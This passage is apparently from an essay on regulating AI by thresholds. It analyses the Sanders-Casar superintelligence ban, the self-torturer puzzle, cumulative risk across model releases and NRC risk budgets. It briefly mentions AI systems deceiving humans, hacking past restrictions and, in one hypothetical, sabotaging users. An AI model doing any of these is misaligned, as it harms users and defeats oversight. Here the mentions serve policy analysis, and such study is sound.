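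The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is a good test. In a summary released before the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar counted a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The bill's definition was narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

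Both versions are vague, but they differ in what they cover. A system that equaled people in many fields and surpassed them in few would have met the earlier definition but not the later one. The change could not have made that difference if the words had no meaning.

Much of the trouble with the definition comes from choices the drafters left open, not from vagueness. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a professional or the best person alive, and the drafters could simply pick one. "Most domains" requires a way of counting domains, and mathematics could be one domain or fifty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking and feared that authoritarians could manipulate its rules. He was responding to the announcement, before the bill's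 text came out, but the worry still applies to "most domains", because whoever chooses the list of tests also chooses, within limits, which systems are illegal.

### The precursor traits

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that falls short of superintelligence but has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen made the main criticism of this part in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The drafters defined these characteristics as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence and listed six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacities to help design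 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The drafters in effect wrote a slippery-slope argument into the bill, since they would ban one thing because it could lead to another. The argument is stronger for AI that automates AI research than for AI that deceives. A system that builds better systems could bring superintelligence closer without further decisions by anyone. It is much less clear how deception would lead there, since poker programs bluff and few people expect them to lead to superintelligence.

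Schlangen objects that the list covers AI already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks "automate" is not open to the same debate.

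The ban probably leaves some systems legal. Programs that tune another program's settings overnight have existed for years, and they automate a small part of AI research. If "automate" means doing any part of the work, the ban reaches far more than the newest models, but even the models METR studied may fall outside it if the word means doing all of the work without people. The rest of the bill supports a narrower reading. As Stan reports, the sponsors would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and later let companies build them under a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. If every such system already had a banned trait, companies would have none to build under a charter. According to Roll Call, Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke of medical breakthroughs.

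Schlangen is arguing that the line is in the wrong place, which is a fair thing to argue about any line and is not the continuum fallacy. The weakest part of the criticism is the complaint that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, without defining it. The prohibition depends on the six traits, so the missing definition may not matter much. The word "greatly" is a matter of degree, but that isn't a fatal flaw either.

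### Notice and breadth

A fair objection to a vague law is that people cannot tell in advance what would break it. This matters a good deal for the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which reportedly carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

US courts enforce the requirement of fair notice through the void-for-vagueness doctrine. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for certain contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because people of ordinary intelligence would have had to guess which rate and which locality it meant. Later decisions added a second concern, that a vague law lets police and prosecutors decide whom to punish.

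The void-for-vagueness doctrine does not require laws to be free of borderline cases. Holmes, writing for the Court in *Nash v. United States* (1913), upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law and remarked that a person's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact the prosecutor has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Whether a model can help design a biological weapon may be very hard to determine, but much of that difficulty is ordinary ignorance, which testing can reduce.

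The phrase "could lead to" is more troubling. Almost any useful ability could lead to superintelligence by some route, and the phrase specifies no probability or time limit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that present "a serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to estimate the risk of an imagined typical version of the crime, regardless of what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A developer might have a similar complaint if they had to guess which imagined futures a prosecutor would consider. Most of this problem would disappear if courts treated the six traits as the complete list.

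Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This exposes more people to the penalties, but recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a developer who had no reason to suspect that her model had a listed trait would not be guilty. The Supreme Court has recognized that a requirement about the defendant's state of mind can make up for some vagueness in a law.

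Overbreadth is a separate complaint from vagueness, and a law can have either fault without the other. Critics who call the bill overbroad mean that it bans too much, although in US constitutional law the term mainly refers to laws that restrict a substantial amount of protected speech. A ban on every program longer than a thousand lines would be precise but far too broad. To show that a law is too broad, a critic needs cases that it clearly covers. Schlangen's argument about today's models therefore depends on the trait clearly applying to them, and a critic who makes that argument cannot consistently claim that no one can tell whether the trait applies.

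Marcus opposes the ban chiefly because it is so broad. One country would permanently ban all research into superhuman AI. He prefers a standard proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could build systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that the systems' alignment, control and oversight were "sufficient". These terms are at least as vague as anything in the bill, but a developer would get the authority's decision before building the system instead of waiting for a jury's. The bill's sponsors could do the same by letting the new department rule in advance on whether a planned system has a banned trait.

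In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would meet some of the objections about breadth, but Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Drafters of a narrower bill would still have to decide how much of the research an AI system may do, and with how much human help, before the ban applies.

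## Why sensible single choices can end badly

Even if the official and the developer agreed exactly on what "safe enough" means, they could still end up at release 100, because the benefits of each release might seem to outweigh the small risk it adds. Philosophers have studied this problem through a case in which nobody is confused about words and every choice looks sensible on its own.

### The self-torturer

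In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear an electrical device permanently. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may compare the settings and then either stay where he is or advance by one and collect $10,000. He can never turn the dial back. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, but the highest settings are agonizing.

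Every week the self-torturer has what Quinn called a "clear and repeatable reason" to advance one setting, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million but is in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to setting 0.

His preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, which means that someone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. No set of numbers can represent what he wants, because the numbers would have to satisfy

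value(0) < value(1) < value(2) < … < value(1,000) < value(0)

No setting is best overall, because each setting from 0 to 999 ranks below the next one up, and setting 1,000 ranks below setting 0.

The standard theory implies that the man is irrational, but Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that his preferences look ordinary. Most people would rather have more money than less, and most would not accept a lifetime of torture for any sum. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's everyday parallels, including one more bite of food, puff of a cigarette or pleasant moment of idleness.

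The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has argued that someone with cyclical preferences can still act on them, since he can always choose between the two options in front of him. That is true, but choosing this way takes the self-torturer to setting 1,000. If he could then buy his way back to 0, he would do so and accept the first $10,000 again. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is clearly irrational, whatever the right view of cyclical preferences in general may be.

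### A stopping point chosen in advance

Quinn proposed that the man should choose a stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He might choose it by comparing only every hundredth setting, because the differences in pain between those settings are obvious. If he prefers setting 300 with $3 million to both setting 200 with $2 million and setting 400 with $4 million, 300 is a reasonable place to stop.

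But when he reaches 300, he will prefer 301. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, explains that Quinn had to reject the Principle of Strategic Readjustment, which lets a rational person change plans whenever a new plan would serve their preferences better. Quinn called the replacement "quasi-deontological", because the man's earlier decision binds him somewhat as a promise would. Similarly, Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that advancing would always satisfy the man's preferences better, but denies that the man always ought to advance.

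Tenenbaum and Raffman object that keeping to the plan seems pointless in the very case it is meant for. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He is $10,000 richer and feels no different, and 26 is still acceptable, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning, answers that a man who abandons his plan at 25 should expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it, because he has little reason to think he would keep to another plan if he could not keep to this one. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person would stop somewhere before 1,000, because 1,000 is plainly unacceptable. They accept that someone who could stop only at a planned setting should keep to the plan. So Bratman's defense works for people, and perhaps organizations, that cannot trust themselves to stop later.

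### Steps that must make a difference

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy argued that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, the man has a trial period in which he tries the settings in different orders and describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Afterwards he sees how often he used each description for each setting. He might have called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent of the time.

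He could not detect this difference by comparing the two settings once. But since he describes settings 0 and 1,000 very differently, the frequencies must change somewhere between them. If he never calls setting 0 agonizing and always calls setting 1,000 agonizing, the frequency rises by an average of 0.1 percentage points per step. He should therefore expect slightly more pain at some settings than at the ones just before them, and can weigh that pain against the money. Suppose it would take $30 million to compensate him for the agony at setting 1,000. That averages $30,000 per step, but he receives only $10,000 per step, so some steps must leave him worse off, even though none seems to.

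In 2006 the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore also defended transitivity. They argued that the version in which no step ever perceptibly increases the pain contradicts itself. They thought that if steps do make the pain slightly but perceptibly worse, the man's mistake is using a shortcut that treats similar things as equal. When he compares settings 400 and 401, the pain is similar, so he ignores it and decides by the money. When he compares settings 0 and 1,000, the pain is very different, so he decides by the pain. His preferences form a cycle because he decides by money for some pairs and by pain for others. Voorhoeve and Binmore expected a rational person to revise these preferences once he saw where the shortcut led.

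One of Tenenbaum and Raffman's objections to Arntzenius and McCarthy is that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the setting at other times. This objection seems weak, because he will have to live at the setting at those other times too. Tenenbaum and Raffman also note that if each cigarette carries the same small chance of cancer, a smoker faces the same trade-off every time and has no tipping point to find.

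In their best objection, Barry has chronic back pain about as bad as the pain at a sensible stopping point on the dial. Researchers he trusts make him a single offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make his back worse by an amount he cannot notice. It seems obvious that he may accept. But if the value of a step depends only on the pain and the money, a step that is a bad bargain in the series is also a bad bargain alone. The standard theory would then require Barry to refuse if the self-torturer should refuse the same step.

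### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution keeps the man's preferences and changes what rationality requires of him. They define a vague project as one that a person does not complete at any definite moment. For example, no single newspaper article will keep an author from finishing her book, but if she always reads another one before returning to work, she will never write it. She never reaches a moment when she has to choose the book. Someone buying milk on the way home does, because if seven stores sell it and he has passed six, he has to stop at the seventh.

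According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the author must do enough writing over the whole period. She is also permitted to write at particular moments, even when she would rather do something else and one more hour would not determine whether she finished. She can therefore be irrational over a year without being irrational at any moment in it. They call this "top-down irrationality".

The self-torturer wants to make enough money and to live a relatively pain-free life, and both projects are vague. He fails at the first if he refuses every offer and at the second if he accepts every offer. He is rational if he stops at a point where he succeeds at both. Barry, by contrast, should take the money, because a single injection does not threaten his project of living without much pain.

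Whether the man chooses irrationally also depends on what he knows. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer who forgets all his previous turns of the dial and does not expect another offer. He could end up in agony without having chosen irrationally. A safety agency would be in a similar position if each reviewer saw one application and knew nothing about the others, but the agency could avoid this by keeping records.

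Their solution does not determine how much pain a given amount of money is worth, and they accept that there may be no general procedure for deciding. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers both their approach and the planning approach incomplete. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), questions whether people have such projects. For example, an author may want her book to be as good as possible, rather than vaguely "good enough". Each hour of work would then make a small difference to something she cares about.

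In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) defends the standard theory by treating the puzzle as a sorites. Elson starts with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. If the shepherd thinks that one stone fewer never matters, he will keep putting off the work. But suppose a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and he has ten hours. He should then watch television for two and a half hours and start. If "cairn" is vague, there is still a time after which waiting is a mistake, although nobody can say exactly when.

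The self-torturer has no target like the cairn, so Elson compares the value of the money with the cost of the pain. In his example, each setting adds 5 units of value in money, while the cost of the pain grows by about a third per setting. His formula gives these values:

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
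| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The man should stop at setting 10. Going on to 11 would make him worse off by less than one unit, but by 16 he would be worse off than if he had never started. This also gives Elson a possible answer about Barry. If Barry is near his best point, accepting the injection is at most a tiny mistake, probably too small to detect by intuition.

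Real people do not have such exact preferences, so the best setting becomes a blurred range. Elson argues that every setting outside the range is definitely worse than some setting inside it, while no setting inside is definitely better than the others. The man should "simply pick some point" in the range.

Asgeirsson replies that the puzzle is not a true sorites. The later steps in the heap argument rest on the assumption that one grain never matters, whereas each of the self-torturer's steps is justified separately, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. Elson's view implies that moving from setting 999 to setting 1,000 is a mistake, which Asgeirsson finds counterintuitive.

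The disagreement is about whether any step makes the pain worse. If no step changes how the self-torturer feels, Asgeirsson is right that each step has a justification, and even Elson admits it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money. If some steps make the pain slightly worse, the money may eventually fail to make up for it. Arntzenius and McCarthy's point about frequencies is a good reason to think that some steps on a real device would make the pain slightly worse.

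### A thousand torturers

Small harms can also add up when many people act once each. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) adapts the case to one victim and a thousand people with a switch each. The victim is in considerable pain when 778 switches have been flipped, but he could not tell the difference if only 777 had. Each person can therefore say that their own switch did no harm. Julia Nefsky calls this the Problem of Collective Harm.

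Kagan's answer was that each person should consider the expected harm, meaning the harm they might do multiplied by its probability. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases make no difference, but a customer who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference of 25 chickens, which comes to one chicken on average. More generally, if n people together do a total harm of B and gain a total benefit of g, and each is equally likely to trigger the harm, then

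expected value of one person's act = (g − B) / n

This is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit. If it is bad for everyone to act, acting is also a bad bet for each person.

The calculation works only if some act triggers the harm, and in the torture case none seems to. Kagan argued that at least one switch must make a difference. If someone asked the victim whether he was in pain, he would say no with no switches flipped and yes with all of them flipped, so his answer must change somewhere in between. Since he is reporting how he feels, a change in his answer indicates a change in how he feels.

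Nefsky objected in 2011 that the victim's answer might change just after someone flips a switch without that switch being the reason. She compared this to an imagined machine that displays only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. When the display changes from 0 to 1 near one kilovolt, the cause is probably some small disturbance in the machine or its surroundings, not the latest increase.

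The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes her example and replies that this confuses the latest increase with the one that mattered. Given the disturbance, there was some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so one of the earlier increases was necessary for the change. This seems right about the display, but it is less clear that a change in what the victim says always corresponds to a change in how much he suffers.

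Even if there are thresholds, the expected harm may not equal an average share of the total. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky draws on the philosopher Mark Budolfson's argument that a supply chain may contain buffers, and that someone who knows about them can be confident that one purchase is far from any threshold. Kagan had already accepted that buying a chicken does no harm if the buyer knows it will not affect the next order. His calculation applies to people who lack such information.

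Philosophers still disagree about how much of Kagan's answer can be defended. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls his approach untenable for the reasons Nefsky gave. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but thinks she did not show that its conclusion is false. If Kagan is wrong, the objection to flipping a switch has to rest on something other than the difference that one flip makes, such as what would happen if everyone did it.

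### Stopping at release 57

The official can rationally stop at release 57 even if stopping at release 58 would have been just as good. Quinn would say she should stop at 57 if she had planned to. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say she may stop anywhere in the acceptable range, and Elson would tell her to pick a point in the range where no release is definitely best. On Arntzenius and McCarthy's view, there may be a single best release, but she is unlikely to know which it is.

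Holmes's answer about arbitrary lines therefore applies to her choice too, so she needs good reasons for the range but not for the exact point within it. The puzzle does not help her find that range. If the models become dangerous around release 30, stopping at release 57 is a mistake, however firmly she keeps to that limit.

The theories disagree about whether she should keep to 57 once she has chosen it. Tenenbaum and Raffman would see nothing wrong with approving release 58 and stopping there. Bratman would ask what she expects to happen next. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can be trusted to stop in time, but this is less convincing for an agency than for one person. The official may leave, her successor may not know why she chose 57, and the next developer can cite the approval of release 58 as a precedent. An agency that expects this has a good reason to keep to its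 limit, apart from the fact that a public limit also helps people who plan around it.

### How AI releases differ from the dial

The self-torturer can never turn the dial back, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Approving one release too many may therefore be less serious, although withdrawal does not undo harm the model has already done. The comparison is closer if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them.

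Unlike the official, the self-torturer also knows where the dial leads and learns nothing new by advancing. The official does not know how dangerous the later releases are, but she may learn something about release 58 by watching release 57 in use. She should be willing to move the limit if she learns something important. Quinn's argument for keeping to a plan does not rule this out, since the self-torturer never gets new evidence. But the developer should have to produce such evidence, and the small difference between releases 57 and 58 does not count, because the official already knew about it when she chose the limit.

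The self-torturer also receives both the money and the pain, whereas a developer receives much of the revenue from a release and other people bear much of the risk. The developer may therefore have no cyclical preferences and do better by continuing past the point where the total harm outweighs the total benefit. Even if the official stops one developer, others may continue. Each can make the torturers' excuse that its own release made no noticeable difference to the danger.

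## How small risks add up

The self-torturer could tell that his pain was increasing by comparing settings far apart on the dial. A developer who takes a small chance of disaster with each release gets no such warning, because every release seems to have gone well until one causes a disaster. The cumulative risk, the probability that at least one of a series of risky steps causes the harm, can become large even if no step is riskier than the first.

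### One percent, a hundred times

Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and so a 99 percent chance of passing safely. If the releases are independent, meaning that what happens with one has no bearing on the others, the chance that two both pass safely is 0.99 × 0.99. For n releases it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. With a risk of p per release, this gives

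cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 1 percent risk of an accident, the risk of at least one accident passes 50 percent at release 69 and reaches about 63 percent at release 100. Adding the 100 risks would give 100 percent, which is too high because it counts a run with two accidents twice. This double counting hardly matters while the total is small. For ten releases, the cumulative risk is 9.6 percent, and adding gives 10 percent.

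The formula can also be used to find how much risk the official can allow per step. To keep the total under 1 percent over 50 equal steps, she can allow only about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000, at each one. If she instead accepts a 1 percent risk for each of the 50 releases, the total is about 39 percent.

The risks in the example of the 100 releases would probably not be equal, because each release may act for 13 percent longer than the one before. If risk rises in proportion to that time and stays small, the last six releases account for just over half of the total. Stopping at release 94 would therefore cut the total risk by about half, although each of the six skipped steps looks as small as any other.

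### Series with no planned end

If a company keeps releasing models indefinitely and every release carries the same risk, however small, the chance of never having an accident shrinks toward zero. That chance can stay above zero only if the risk per release falls fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay finite.

To see why, let the risks be p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with none of them equal to 1. The chance of surviving every step is

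(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is never more than e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)). If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the risks add up to less than 1. The chance of an accident in those steps is at most that sum, so there is some chance of surviving them all.

A company that starts with a 1 percent risk of an accident and halves the risk each time faces a total risk of at most 2 percent, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. But if the risk shrinks more slowly, from 1 percent to ½ percent, then ⅓ percent, then ¼ percent and so on, the sum grows without limit and an accident is eventually certain.

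"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. On that last schedule, 100 releases carry a total risk of about 5 percent, and it would take more than 10^29 releases to reach 50 percent. For any series that people will carry out, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would stay finite if the series never ended. In practice, it is harder to know whether the risks shrink at all, since safety work would have to improve faster than more capable models add danger.

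### When the steps share one danger

The formula assumes that each release's risk is independent of the others. But suppose the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether the training method behind all the releases produces models that sabotage their users. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it does, and that if it does, the first release will cause an accident. Release 1 then carries a 1 percent risk, as before, but the other 99 add nothing, because a safe first release would show that the method is sound.

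There are cases in between. If the flaw exists with probability q, and each release of a flawed model has a chance r of setting it off, then

cumulative risk = q × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

The unknown fact might also be where the danger begins. A developer might be sure that exactly one of the 100 releases will be the first to cause an accident, but have no idea which. The chance is then 1 percent for each, and the total reaches 100 percent. All four cases start from the same 1 percent:

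| Source of the danger | Total after 1 release | After 10 | After 100 | Risk of release 11 if the first 10 were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 1% chance each time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 1% |
| A flaw with a 10% chance of existing, which each release has a 10% chance of setting off | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| A flaw with a 1% chance of existing, which the first release sets off | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
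| A danger that begins at one unknown release out of 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1.1% |

Someone who knows only that the risk is "1 percent per release" therefore knows very little about the total risk. The same is true of the stricter allowance of 0.02 percent, which comes to 1 percent over 50 releases if the risks are independent, but only 0.02 percent if they all depend on one flaw that the first release would reveal.

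A record of safe releases is weaker evidence than it seems about which kind of risk is present. If each release carries an independent 1 percent risk, 100 releases have a 37 percent chance of all being safe. If there is instead a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that the first release would reveal, they have a 99 percent chance. So 100 safe releases favor the shared flaw by less than 3 to 1, and 10 safe releases hardly favor it at all. If the danger begins at an unknown point, each safe release even raises the risk of the next one. After 50 safe releases, the risk of release 51 has doubled to 2 percent.

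Investigators can learn more from the causes of failures and near misses. A shared flaw should turn up again when testers look for it in other releases, while independent accidents should have unrelated causes. Knowing what the releases have in common also helps. If they differ only in color scheme, the safety of one is good evidence that the next is safe. But a model allowed to act for sixteen hours can do things that a model limited to one minute doesn't have time to do, so the early releases in the example are poor evidence about the later ones.

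### Safeguards that fail together

A shared cause of failure can lower the total risk of a series of releases, but it makes backup systems less reliable. Suppose a nuclear plant has two backup pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 emergency out of 10,000. If only a flood can disable the pumps, and it always disables both, they both fail in 1 emergency out of 100. A developer who relies on two safety filters trained on the same data may have the same problem.

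Uncertainty about a shared failure rate has a similar effect, even when the pumps fail independently. Suppose both pumps are the same model, and engineers think its failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average rate is 1 percent, and squaring it gives a 0.01 percent chance that both pumps fail. But the correct chance is the average of the two squared rates, about 0.018 percent, so the first figure is too low by almost half.

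Engineers call these problems common-cause failure and state-of-knowledge correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses both in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which is for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licenses. Under the guide, analysts should vary estimates together when they rest on the same uncertain number. After a failure, owners should find out whether the cause was isolated or could affect other equipment. They should also phase in a change if it affects many parts of the plant and its effects are uncertain, which limits the damage if the parts turn out to share a fault.

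### Risks too small to count

One could try to avoid these calculations by ignoring any risk below a certain size. This is the de minimis principle, from the Latin for "about trifles". Some supporters set the threshold by probability alone, often at around one in a million over a lifetime, and others by probability multiplied by severity. Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a large risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it, but she has still taken the risk into account.

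The philosopher Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million, and concluded that the threshold for ignoring a risk must be vague. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reply that no single threshold, vague or sharp, suits every situation. Peterson thought nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but in an imaginary population of 10^20 people, a risk that small would kill about 100 million.

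Critics of ignoring small risks mainly object that whether a risk counts as negligible depends on how finely someone divides the activity. Suppose a chemical gives each exposed person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance of even one death is about 1 percent, and the council might call that negligible. If 1,000 such councils ignore the risk for this reason, they should expect about ten deaths in total, and at least one is almost certain.

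A developer could use the same trick over time. If the official ignores risks below 0.1 percent, the developer can split a release with a 1 percent risk into twenty updates with a 0.05 percent risk each. The developer could even divide the outcomes of a single release by day. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening this year has, on average, less than a 0.003 percent chance of happening on any given day. The official can block this last trick by ignoring a set of outcomes only if their combined probability is below the threshold, but she still has to decide which releases to combine.

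Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the alternative to slicing is to apply the principle to the whole population over all time. A regulator considering one new chemical would then also have to predict which other chemicals will follow it. No one can do this, and even trying would take effort that the principle was meant to save.

Ignoring small risks completely faces a further objection. If two playground paints are alike except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition, ignoring that risk makes the paints equally good, which is plainly wrong. According to *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, the objection also applies to a threshold based on how abnormal an event would be, rather than how improbable. A defender of either threshold could use ignored risks to break ties, but would still have to reject the safer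 paint if it cost a penny more.

Defenders of the de minimis principle usually reply that it is a practical shortcut. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif called it useful for handling risk in practice, which Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) disputed in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. Lundgren and Stefánsson grant that ignoring tiny risks may give the same answer as a full comparison of costs and benefits if such risks are unusually expensive to remove. This is a fair reason not to study every tiny risk in depth, but the risks should still be recorded, because writing down a small number takes almost no effort and is the only way to notice that there have been a thousand of them.

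### Risk budgets

A risk budget is a limit on total risk, set in advance, and each step uses up part of it. The official might set a budget of 1 percent and divide it equally among 50 releases. If she doesn't know how many releases there will be, she can let each one use at most half of what remains, so that the total never exceeds 1 percent.

She can add up the risks of the releases and stop at 1 percent without knowing whether the releases are independent. The chance of at least one accident is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 1 percent in every case in the table, provided that each risk she enters is correct. If the releases share one flaw, the sum may make her too cautious. She also does not have to predict future releases, because she only needs to know how much of the 1 percent the earlier ones have used.

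With a budget, she can also answer the developer's usual complaint. She can agree that release 58 is hardly riskier than release 57 and still refuse it, because the first 57 releases have used up the allowed risk.

### How the US nuclear regulator does it

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the best-known working example of something close to a risk budget. Plant owners use a probabilistic risk assessment, which is a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident. From this they estimate the core damage frequency, or how often they would expect serious damage to the reactor's core. An owner who wants to test a valve less often, for instance, calculates how much the change would raise that frequency. The NRC treats the result as follows:

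| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits are ten times lower for large early releases of radioactive material. Besides meeting the limits, owners must keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection. The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as it approaches one.

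The first row of the table could allow a large increase in risk if it is split into small changes. A plant that starts at 2 in 100,000 could make about 80 changes, each just under the one-in-a-million limit, before its total reached 1 in 10,000. The NRC's main protection against this is its guidance that owners should track the cumulative effect of their changes. The risk model should already include earlier changes, and owners should list any approved or pending ones that it leaves out. If a plant's total appears to be considerably above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk rather than increase it. Owners may also submit several changes together, but they should not offset an increase in risk from likely events, such as a burst tube, with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake.

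These rules make the guide weaker than a strict budget. Tracking would reveal the 80 small changes, but the NRC has no fixed limit that would require it to refuse the last of them. The main principle in a 1997 draft, quoted by the NRC (1997), required that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" be small. In the 2018 version, the principle covers only the increases, and the instruction to track their cumulative effect is separate.

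Under a limit per reactor-year, the total risk also grows with the number of reactors and the years they run. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year for 40 years, and their risks were independent, the chance of core damage in at least one would be about 33 percent.

### A firmer cap, with less review

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to extend this approach to changes that owners may make without its approval. Owners now generally need approval for a change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or equipment malfunctions. "Minimal" is vague, and many minimal increases can add up to more than a minimal one. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners show that an increase is minimal by using a risk model that the NRC has already accepted for another purpose.

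The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives two limits. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, half the limit in the first row of the table. The cumulative figure would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The second limit makes this more like a true budget, because halving the size of the steps only doubles the number an owner can take.

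The committee, which advises the NRC, generally supported the proposal but saw a weakness. Deciding whether a change preserves safety margins and layers of protection takes judgment, and NRC staff currently check the owners' judgment when they review requests. The committee recommended that the staff audit the first changes that owners approve for themselves. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

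### A risk budget for AI

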